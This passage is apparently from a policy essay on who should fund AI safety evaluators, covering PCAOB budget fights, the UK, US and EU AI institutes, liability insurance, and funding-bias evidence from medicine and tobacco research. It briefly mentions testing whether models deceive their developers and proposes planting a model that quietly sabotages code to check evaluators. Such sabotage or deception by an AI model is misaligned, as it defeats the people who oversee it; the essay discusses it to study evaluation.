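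A much bigger threat came in 2025, when the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, give its work to the SEC and bar the SEC from collecting the fee. Flook (2025) reports in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate* that the SEC had asked for up to $100 million to do the work, about a quarter of the PCAOB's budget. The plan failed because the Senate's adviser on procedure ruled that it needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, which its supporters were very unlikely to get.

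The SEC then approved a 2026 PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that the fee "functions as a tax" and called budget control a crucial check on the PCAOB's power, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Thomson Reuters reported that the fee fell by almost a fifth and that the PCAOB expected to lose 47 of its 864 staff that year.

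Atkins has a point that there should be a check on how much a regulator can charge companies, but the same check lets a government that dislikes strict audits weaken them without repealing any law. AI companies are richer and closer to the White House than most of those who pay the PCAOB's fee, and they could lobby for the same treatment. The reserve that Kalkar and colleagues propose would help an evaluator finish its work after a sudden cut, but it would do little if a government kept the budget low for years.

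## The case for payment by governments or insurers

A levy can make an evaluator's income more secure, but the fund that distributes the money loses nothing if the evaluator misses a danger. By contrast, an insurer that relies on a careless report about an AI company has to pay the resulting claims. When a government relies on one, its citizens suffer the harm, and its taxpayers often cover the costs the company can't. Supporters of payment by governments or insurers therefore expect them to want accurate assessments, even unwelcome ones.

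Insurers bear the loss more directly than governments do, because it appears in their own accounts. A minister who approved weak testing pays nothing personally and may have left office before anything goes wrong. Governments also want the jobs, taxes and influence that a successful AI industry brings, so a harsh report can harm their interests.

### What Britain, America and the EU have now

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It also makes comparisons that no single company would be likely to order. For example, it found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For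 most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute can't legally force companies to hand over models, so it depends on agreements with them.

Its American counterpart, long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also depends on voluntary cooperation. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In October 2026 Britain announced another £120 million (about $161 million) for its institute, roughly 16 times the American centre's annual budget.

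The European Union's AI Office has far stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require access to them and order companies to fix problems. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission, which runs the office, can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after it got these powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

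But the EU has few people to use these powers. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A New York Times investigation, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, put the office's safety unit at about 40 people in September. The investigation also found a gap in the law, which generally exempts tests that a company runs before releasing a model. The Hugging Face attack happened during such a test, so it was unclear whether the office could act. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post (Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

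No public body yet combines Britain's budget with Europe's legal powers.

### Secrets and voters

Some tests need information that only a government has. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, an evaluator has to know which of the model's answers are right, and governments keep many of the relevant details secret. A government can show them to staff with security clearance, while a nonprofit or a consulting firm would have to ask for them. A government can also act quickly on what it finds, for instance by warning a power company that a new model can break into its control systems.

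Governments are also accountable in a way that private evaluators aren't. Voters can remove a government that ignores a danger, and legislators can question its officials between elections. When the American centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, members of Congress asked why. If METR stopped publishing, its donors could complain, but the public would have no right to an explanation.

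Americans already rely on government-funded safety testing for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency, crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Its staff can be wrong, but they don't depend on carmakers for future work.

### When the government changes its mind

A government that pays for an evaluator can also tell it what to look for. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023 and asked it to study social harms, such as bias and manipulation of public opinion, as well as security. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) noted that the institute had earlier invited grant applications on some of the subjects it was now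 dropping.

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied that its focus had been on security from the start. Governments are entitled to set priorities, and an institute with a narrower focus may do better work. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, warned that a range of harms could now go unaddressed. Donors also leave such gaps, but an evaluator can look for another donor.

The American centre has had a harder time. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November two anonymous former officials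 said the centre was becoming more closely connected to the White House, and that its staff were now expected to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or withhold findings to please the industry. Others think the centre's ties to the White House could bring it more attention and money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders can't easily check while the centre keeps its reports private.

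### Governments as customers and promoters

On the day Britain renamed its institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. The two decisions may have been unrelated, but since then one part of the British government has been testing Anthropic's models while another has been looking for ways to use them.

The government's ties to AI companies have grown. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which announced the extra £120 million for testing, also announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, which could be worth more than the increase in the institute's budget. The credits go to the laboratory, not the institute, so they don't pay the people who test the models. But a minister who receives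 a damning report on either company will know that another government project depends on its credits.

The same package included another £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. If the government eventually has to test a model from a company it partly owns, it will have much the same conflict of interest as the donors with Anthropic shares.

People also move between governments and the industry. Paul Christiano, whose seat on the board of OpenAI's foundation drew attention to METR, worked at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Jade Leung came to the British institute from OpenAI. In September 2026 she became its vice-chair and also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She can probably advise ministers better because she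 knows what the tests found, but she also helps to lead testing whose results might reflect badly on policy she has a role in.

Governments could rely less on former company staff if they could train and keep their own, but they usually set pay by grade, so they can't easily match a company's offer to one valuable specialist. At the highest salary METR reported for 2024, the American centre's entire budget would pay for 41 people and leave nothing for computing power.

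### Laws, longer budgets and contractors

The usual way to protect a public body from political interference is to give it a legal basis and several years of funding. In June 2026 the science committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to put the American centre into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

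The bill would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre. But it would only authorise spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money. The bill also barely addressed that year's main problems, the loss of two directors and the end of publication. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish results would address these more directly. Even then, the accounting board's experience shows that a determined government can put pressure on a body with a strong legal basis.

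Giving officials the legal power to inspect a model doesn't ensure that their superiors will want them to use it. The EU has gone furthest in writing such powers into law, but it still faces political pressure. According to the New York Times investigation, fears about competitiveness slowed the AI Act, and the Commission was reluctant to increase regulation in case other countries didn't follow.

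Governments can get around their own pay scales by hiring outside contractors, which can pay market salaries. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests deciding case by case who should develop a test. Government staff could design it themselves or with a contractor, the government could give a grant to an independent group, or, for some tests, the AI companies could do the work despite their conflict of interest. A sensible division would keep tests that involve state secrets inside government and contract out most of the others. METR's work for the European AI Office is a small example of such contracting. Contractors do, however, have to think about whether the government will renew their contracts.

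### Why an insurer might want the truth

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, wants insurers to do the job that current bills give to IVOs. He proposes in AI Frontiers that frontier AI companies be required to carry liability insurance, as car owners are in nearly every US state.

His argument depends on the companies being liable for the harm they cause. An insurer pays only when its client owes damages, so if courts never hold AI companies responsible, the harm costs their insurers nothing. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point in response to a draft report for California that suggested insurance could work by itself.

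Weil then argues that liability isn't enough either. A company worth $50 billion can't pay $500 billion in damages, so once the harm passes $50 billion, further harm makes no financial difference to the company. We also can't count on customers to demand safety. Weil thinks the laboratory UL can take manufacturers' money to certify electrical goods because the person who buys a toaster is usually the one it might burn. But a rogue AI agent could attack a hospital that had never bought anything from the agent's developer.

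Compulsory insurance gives the insurer a financial reason to judge an AI company's risks accurately. If it charges too little for the risk, it pays out more than it earns, and if it charges too much, the company buys from a competitor. Because the insurer can lose money throughout the policy, it also has a reason to keep monitoring the company, and it can require fixes as a condition of cover. A major new training run would lead to a new assessment. The insurer could hire an outside evaluator for this, who would then be working for a client that wants to know about problems.

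Weil adds that the government wouldn't need to understand AI, only to set a minimum amount of cover and make sure that insurers could pay. Checking that insurers could pay seems manageable, since states already check the finances of other insurers. Setting the minimum is harder than he suggests, because a legislature that can't judge how much damage a model might do will struggle to say whether its developer needs $1 billion of cover or $100 billion.

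I find the argument convincing for harms that happen often. Suppose an AI company causes many small accidents that lead to $40 million in insurance claims a year, and a careless insurer charges only $25 million. The insurer loses about $15 million a year and soon notices. Now suppose claims still average $40 million a year, but the average comes from a 1% annual chance of a single $4 billion loss. The careless insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and during that time it will seem to have judged the risk better than its stricter rivals. Unlike paid auditors, insurers at least have to hold capital against such losses.

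An insurer may also decide that close scrutiny isn't worth the cost. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that cyber insurance is profitable even though insurers struggle to judge individual clients, because they can base premiums on traits such as a client's size and industry. Such premiums discourage a company from taking on more risky activity, but they don't reward it for being careful, and they create no work for evaluators. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify clients' claims about their security. Trout is more hopeful because cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously, and he thinks red-teaming could do something similar for AI.

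An insurer wants to avoid paying claims, which isn't quite the same as wanting to prevent harm. Trout describes cases in which lawyers supplied by cyber insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing findings with the client that had been attacked, because the findings might have become evidence of negligence. An evaluator working for an AI company's insurer could face the same pressure. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

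### Reactors and crash tests

The best evidence that insurers assess risk well comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, American insurers estimated about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), while the latest government report estimated one every 20,000. With 100 reactors, that would mean an incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. Trout says that only the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude.

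Both stood to lose from an accident, but only the insurers had to put a price on it. The comparison supports Weil's view, with some reservations. It is a single case, and insurers have a reason to guess high, because a higher estimate justifies a higher premium. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance business. (The research came first, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), his longer paper, states that the company didn't fund it.)

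Weil's example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers founded in 1959 and still fund. It publishes crash-test ratings and also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car the driver buys. Insurers pay for this because safer cars mean fewer claims, and carmakers neither choose the tester nor pay it.

Trout credits insurers with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the 20th century. We can't tell how much of this came from the crash ratings, because the institute didn't exist for the first 59 years of the century, and roads, medicine and government rules also improved. The same problem arises with workplace insurance. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers clearly liable for injuries. Insurers' inspectors and safety engineers contributed to this, but so did better machines.

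The institute can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the maker, but nobody can buy an unreleased AI model. An insurer would have to make its evaluators' access to the model a condition of coverage.

### Insurers that don't want the business

Many insurers currently prefer not to cover AI at all. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Standard forms for excluding AI became available in January 2026, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. CSIS reports that by April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from company policies.

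Frontier AI companies can buy some insurance, but not nearly enough. CSIS says OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. Specialist AI policies usually have limits of $25 million to $50 million.

Weil replies that companies have little reason to buy cover for damages they could never pay anyway, so the law has to create the demand. That is partly right, but insurers are also holding back because they can't see how their clients use AI, and because one faulty model could harm thousands of clients at the same time. If a law made companies buy insurance but let insurers fill the policies with exclusions, companies would comply and insurers would have little reason to examine the companies. The law would have to specify which harms a policy must cover.

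An insurance requirement would also have to define who counts as an insurer. Large companies often insure themselves through a subsidiary, known as a captive, and Trout says Google and Microsoft already do. If Google could meet the requirement this way, its own subsidiary would be assessing its risk.

If no outside insurer would sell the required cover, AI companies would have to stop work. Weil says that when a company can't afford its premium, the system is steering it away from work that isn't worth the risk. This is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger. But insurers might refuse cover only because they don't understand the technology, and that would impose a ban that no legislature voted for. CSIS admits some discomfort with this because insurers are not democratically accountable and don't have to consider the public interest.

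Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that belongs to its customers. The AI companies would pay premiums according to their risk and cover one another's losses. Rajiv Dattani, the METR board member, also argues for a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). He says it would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. A mutual resembles an industry pool, except that its members pay for one another's accidents, which gives each of them a good reason to want strict tests for the others. If the companies won't form a mutual, Trout would have the government force insurers to offer the cover jointly.

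### Losses that no insurer could pay

Weil's argument is weakest for the largest risks. Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of capital covers a client that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm to the public is $5 billion a year, but the insurer can't lose more than its $5 billion of capital, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year. The premium would reflect a thousandth of the expected harm, and the insurer would have very little reason to pay for tests that might detect the danger.

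Weil accepts this, writing that for such risks insurers "would have no more at stake than a paid auditor", and he recommends them only for losses that private money can cover. He also argues that many precautions reduce both kinds of risk. Better containment during testing, for example, would help prevent an ordinary break-in as well as a disaster. He is probably right, but an insurer would have no reason to pay for a test that was useful only against a disaster.

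Several proposals would put more money at stake. Frontier AI companies could share liability for a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do for reactor accidents. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give them a reason to monitor one another. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money that they could lose if a defined disaster occurs, in return for regular payments from an AI company. Both would help, but the money could still run out. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than the AI companies and any likely group of investors could pay.

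Some proposals therefore make the government the insurer. Trout (2024) proposes that it run a disaster insurance programme and charge developers a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used. The fees could pay for safety research, much as a levy would. But if the fee depended only on computing power, a careless company would pay the same as a careful one for a training run of the same size.

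Weil suggests copying the American programme for terrorism insurance, in which the government shares the largest losses. That programme covers up to $100 billion a year, and a disaster as costly as COVID-19 would cost 160 times as much. If Congress raised the limit, taxpayers would bear the risk that insurers had the least reason to examine. The government would need its own evaluators for that risk, which is why Weil also wants "targeted public oversight" of risks that the premiums don't reflect.

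## Whether industry money changes findings

The main argument for a levy, a pool or government testing is that evaluators paid by an AI company will report different findings from evaluators paid by someone else. Some people agree that money from an interested party biases research, even when the researchers are honest. Others think good methods keep results accurate whoever pays, especially if the work is peer reviewed. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) report that they met this second view when they shared a draft about technology companies' grants to universities. Well-meaning academics couldn't see how the money would sway research and thought peer review was protection enough. Abdalla and Abdalla also point out that Google has taken the first view when it was convenient, questioning critical work by a nonprofit, the Campaign for Accountability, solely because Google's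 rival Oracle funded the group.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have published thousands of fairly similar trials and disclosed who paid for them. This lets researchers measure the funding effect, the tendency of studies paid for by an interested party to reach conclusions that favour it.

### Drugs and medical devices

The standard source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, a research network that pools medical evidence. In the latest version, from 2017, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked,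 and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

A risk ratio is one proportion divided by another. If 50 of every 100 studies without company money find that a drug works, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would find the same. With the same starting point, a ratio of 1.34 means that about 67 would reach a favourable conclusion. Even if money caused the whole gap, 50 of the 64 favourable results would have been favourable without it. Readers have no way to pick out the other 14, so they would accept those too if they trusted every company-sponsored study, and would lose a lot of sound work if they ignored them all.

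Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. AI safety evaluators mostly look for harm, so the review's comparison of how studies reported side effects is the closest match to their work. That comparison is nearly useless, though, because it includes only four papers and the true ratio could plausibly be anything from 0.64 to 2.93.

Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the sponsored studies had weaker methods. They found no difference on most standard measures, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and how many patients they lost track of. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. These studies still favoured the sponsor more than other studies did, which suggests that good methods alone are not enough to prevent bias.

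### The same drugs with different sponsors

There is an innocent explanation for much of this. If a drug company spends its money on testing the most promising drugs, its trials should succeed more often.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same alternatives but had different funders. For example, Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

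The innocent explanation is partly right, because Oostrom found that companies do test drugs that are more effective. They also tend to compare them with weaker drugs. Both habits widen the gap between sponsored and unsponsored trials in a simple count, but neither can explain the 49%, because Oostrom compared the same drugs each time.

Selective publication explained most of the gap. Trials were more likely to be published when the manufacturer's drug did well, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. The dose, the length of the trial and the kind of patients explained very little. Most of the individual trials may therefore have been honest, even though the published record as a whole misled doctors. The study covers only psychiatric drugs, and Oostrom couldn't rule out unreported differences in trial design.

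### Second-hand smoke and sugary drinks

The gap between industry-linked and independent findings can be far larger when an industry has more to lose. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, and 29 of those were written by people with ties to the tobacco industry. The odds of a review reaching that conclusion were 88.4 times higher if its authors had such ties. The review's topic, year, peer review status and quality, which two assessors graded without knowing who had written it, didn't predict its conclusion.

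The figure of 88 is a ratio of odds, which compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so it doesn't mean that authors with ties were 88 times as likely to call the smoke harmless. Suppose 90 of 100 reviews by authors with ties called it harmless, compared with 10 of 100 other reviews. The authors with ties would be nine times as likely to say so, but their odds would be 9 to 1 and the others' odds 1 to 9, giving an odds ratio of 81. The real figure is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 16 to 477, but even 16 would be a very strong association.

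In nutrition, *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined 17 reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. The reviews contained 18 conclusions because one treated adults and children separately. Reviewers with ties to food companies concluded that the evidence didn't establish a link in five of six cases (83%), compared with two of 12 (17%) for reviewers without such ties. The risk ratio is 5, though with so few reviews the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 19.

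The food industry had paid for four of the six reviews with ties to it. Three of those four stated that the funder had played no part in choosing the studies or interpreting the results. Many AI evaluators promise roughly the same separation from their funders. Only one of the six reviews found a link, so at least two of those three reached the conclusion that suited the industry.

A gap between two groups of studies doesn't show which group is wrong. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues thought it unlikely that researchers without industry ties had exaggerated out of dislike for drinks companies, partly because the largest and best later trials in children also supported the link.

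Every researcher has biases, but Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007) argued in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* that industry funding is different. Other biases tend to cancel out, because scientists who build careers on a theory are opposed by others who build careers on refuting it, whereas an industry's money always pushes findings in the same direction. This is a good argument, but it also applies to other funders. If most AI evaluators depended on donors who were afraid of AI, that money could also push findings consistently in one direction.

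### How a finding can change without fraud

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies can shape what the public learns about their products, mostly without anyone faking data. (Bak-Coleman, the lead author, also criticised the AI Evaluator Forum.) Companies have the same opportunities in AI evaluations, starting with the choice of question.

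The tobacco industry funded research into whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer, and Coca-Cola has funded work on obesity and lack of exercise. These questions can be worth studying, but they still draw attention away from the funder's product. Similarly, an AI company could pay for excellent tests of whether customers can misuse its model to design a virus, but fund no tests of whether the model would deceive the company's own staff.

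The choice of comparison can also change a finding. To measure how much a model helps beginners plan a cyberattack, an evaluator can compare beginners who have the model with beginners who don't. The model will look dangerous if the group without it has only a textbook, but will seem to add very little if that group has a search engine and last year's best model. Either comparison is defensible, and a company about to release the model will probably prefer the second.

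Evaluators also have to decide what to measure. When Twitter studied its crowd-sourced fact-checks, it measured how much less people engaged with a post after a note appeared on it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that most of the sharing had already happened by then, so measuring total sharing would have led to a very different conclusion. Similarly, an AI company might report that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests. But if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through the same model's refusals at least once.

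A weak test can make a harmful product look safe. Many studies of social media ask people to give it up for a few weeks, which may not be long enough to undo harm that built up over years. Similarly, a model that fails a dangerous task at first may manage it after evaluators have spent a month building better tools for it. If their contract allows only a week, their report that the model failed will be true but will miss what it might do with those tools.

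The choice of statistical standard can also change a finding. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted a result as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. Studies of possible harm in the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used a stricter standard. In one of them, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. The measure of that probability was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, and the study treated the result as not significant. It would have counted under the 10% rule. The correction is normal practice, but using a tougher standard for harms than for benefits is a problem. AI evaluators face similar choices. If a model completes a dangerous task in two of 20 runs, they can report a 10% success rate or report that the model can do the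 task.

The wording of a finding can change even when the numbers stay the same. Cochrane found that sponsored studies had conclusions that matched their results less often than other studies did. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" and "our tests were too weak to tell" may describe the same experiment. Anthropic similarly summarized its staff survey more confidently than the answers justified.

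Finally, a company can withhold the result. Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that a German laboratory owned by Philip Morris found that the smoke drifting from a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but did not publish the work. An AI company could likewise commission ten evaluations and cite only the seven it liked. If AI research resembles research on psychiatric drugs, withholding results may be the most important way industry money changes findings.

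Selective publication may also be the easiest problem to fix. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance, and Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect afterwards. Other medical practices were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain all of the drop. A public register that listed each AI evaluation before it began would at least show which ones never produced a report.

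### What people have measured in AI

Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' support for research on AI ethics with the tobacco industry's support for science after 1954. They argue that in both cases the money grew when public opinion soured and legislators began to take an interest. They looked at computer scientists at four leading universities and found 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace. Large technology companies had directly funded 19 of them. When they also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, they found financial ties for 32 of the 33. They could not determine whether another 16 had such ties.

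This history is useful, but it doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's findings, because Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties and didn't compare results. They also accept that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and few people would say that about cigarettes. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to hand over documents that revealed their intentions. No similar archive exists for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies set out to influence academics.

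Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that 12% of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. They may be cited more because they are better, since the companies have the most computing power and can hire very good researchers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research on language technology, warns that universities are vulnerable because they rely on industry for those resources.

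The most thorough study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received a grant from one of them, or written a paper with one of their employees. This definition is broad, since a past paper with a Google employee counts as a tie even if the new paper is about Facebook. But the search relied on public records and missed private gifts, shares and consulting.

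The industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. We would expect this if companies preferred scientists to blame users rather than products. The money might have changed what scientists wanted to study, or the companies might have found scientists who already wanted to study those topics. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues can't tell which, and they leave the question of biased findings to future work.

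None of these studies, and no other known study, compares the results of AI evaluations by who paid for them. The claim that company money distorts AI evaluations therefore rests on analogy with other industries and on some evidence about which subjects technology research covers.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Even in medicine, the effect of industry funding varies. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* found that commercially funded trials reported better results than nonprofit-funded ones in cancer, infectious disease and neurology, but had no clear advantage in diabetes, cardiovascular disease or autoimmunity. Trials of devices and procedures showed no difference by funder. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* also found essentially no link between industry involvement and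 the size of the treatment effect in heart trials, but industry had funded 88% of those trials, so there were few others to compare them with.

The older studies may also exaggerate the effect of industry funding. Lundh and others who studied the same subject as the Cochrane review have since built a larger database. In *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*, which describes it, Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues warn that earlier work often risked confounding, where some other difference between the trials produces the gap, and reporting bias. Researchers who find that company money distorts science may be more likely to publish than those who find no effect. Preliminary figures from the new database, presented at the Peer Review Congress, put the ratio between commercial and other trials at 0.90, where 1 would mean no difference.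 That suggests a modest effect, though it wasn't the team's main analysis.

Mixed funding may also help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of highly cited trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded by industry and others. The two groups may have tested different kinds of treatment, so the extra funders don't necessarily explain the difference.

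It is hard to say whether industry funding would affect the findings of AI evaluations more or less than those of drug trials. Drug researchers mostly use standard outcomes, whereas AI evaluators invent many of their own tests and so have more room to choose ones that make a model look good. But a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, while outsiders can repeat many AI tests cheaply once a model is public, so a company that published a slanted result about a public model would risk embarrassment. The most important evaluations, though, are done on unreleased models, where very few people could check the results.

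I still expect industry money to have some effect on findings about AI. The drug results show that honest people using good methods can produce a slanted record, and nothing about AI seems likely to prevent that. But the evidence falls well short of showing that every company-funded evaluation is worthless.

### A fair comparison for AI

Oostrom's method would suit AI if there were enough evaluations. Researchers would look for pairs of reports on the same model version and the same risk, where the developer had paid for only one. They would have to include unpublished reports. Both evaluators would also need the same access, because someone who has spent a month inside the company may find more than someone with a public account, whoever is paying.

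Such pairs must be rare, because system cards cite few outside evaluations and those are spread across many models and risks. It would also be hard to decide which result favoured the developer. A drug company wants its drug to work, but an AI company may want its model to score high at finding flaws in software and low at breaking into it, even though the two tasks take much the same skill.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. Someone could train a model to have a known fault, such as quietly sabotaging certain kinds of code, and mix that model in with ordinary ones. An outside body would then assign evaluators to the models at random. The developer would pay for half of the assessments and a neutral fund for the other half, with the same fee, access and deadline. The evaluators would agree beforehand to occasional hidden checks, but wouldn't know which jobs were checks. Judges who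 didn't know who had paid would read every report and record whether the evaluators reported the fault and how seriously they treated it.

The planted fault is the best part of this design because there would be a right answer to check evaluators' findings against. The research on sugary drinks had no such check, so people could argue about which group of reviewers was biased. The experiment could also detect evaluators who exaggerated, by counting how often they reported serious faults in models that had none.

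The experiment would have to be fairly large. If evaluators found the fault 80% of the time on neutral money and 60% of the time on company money, it would need about 80 assessments of faulty models in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Sixteen evaluators could each do ten assessments, five on each kind of payment, which would also keep differences in their skill from distorting the comparison. This would be expensive, but probably not compared with what Anthropic expects to spend on embedded evaluation.

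The experiment should also have a third group, in which the developer picks the evaluator and decides whether to rehire it. In the other two groups, an outside body picks the evaluator, so a difference between them would show the effect of payment alone, and that effect might be small.

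## Whether the harm comes from paying or from choosing

A company that pays for an evaluation usually also picks the evaluator and decides whether to hire it again. The remedy depends on which part of this arrangement causes the harm, though critics of company money tend to attack all of it. If evaluators soften their reports because they fear losing the client, a company can safely pay as long as someone else does the hiring. Illinois could then keep its audit law and have a state agency assign the auditors. If the money itself causes the bias, assignment won't be enough. Supporters of levies and pools mostly assume, perhaps without noticing, that the problem is the hiring, because under their schemes the money still comes from the companies.

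### What an honest report costs the auditor

DeAngelo (1981) gives the classic account of why dismissal matters in *Auditor independence, 'low balling,' and disclosure regulation*. In this account, accounting firms compete for a new client by bidding less than the first audit will cost them, then make the money back in later years, when they know the client's books and can audit them cheaply. The client can take those later profits away by unexpectedly changing auditors, which gives it bargaining power. Simunic and Stein (1986) summarise and criticise this argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*.

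In a simple model, an auditor who cares only about money reports honestly when the expected cost of leniency is larger than the expected cost of honesty. The expected cost of honesty is *d × m / r*, where *d* is the added chance of dismissal after an unfavorable report, *m* is the auditor's yearly profit from the client, and *r* is the discount rate, so that a profit of *m* every year is worth *m / r* today. The expected cost of leniency is *q × L*, where *q* is the chance that someone exposes the lenient report and *L* is what the auditor would then lose.

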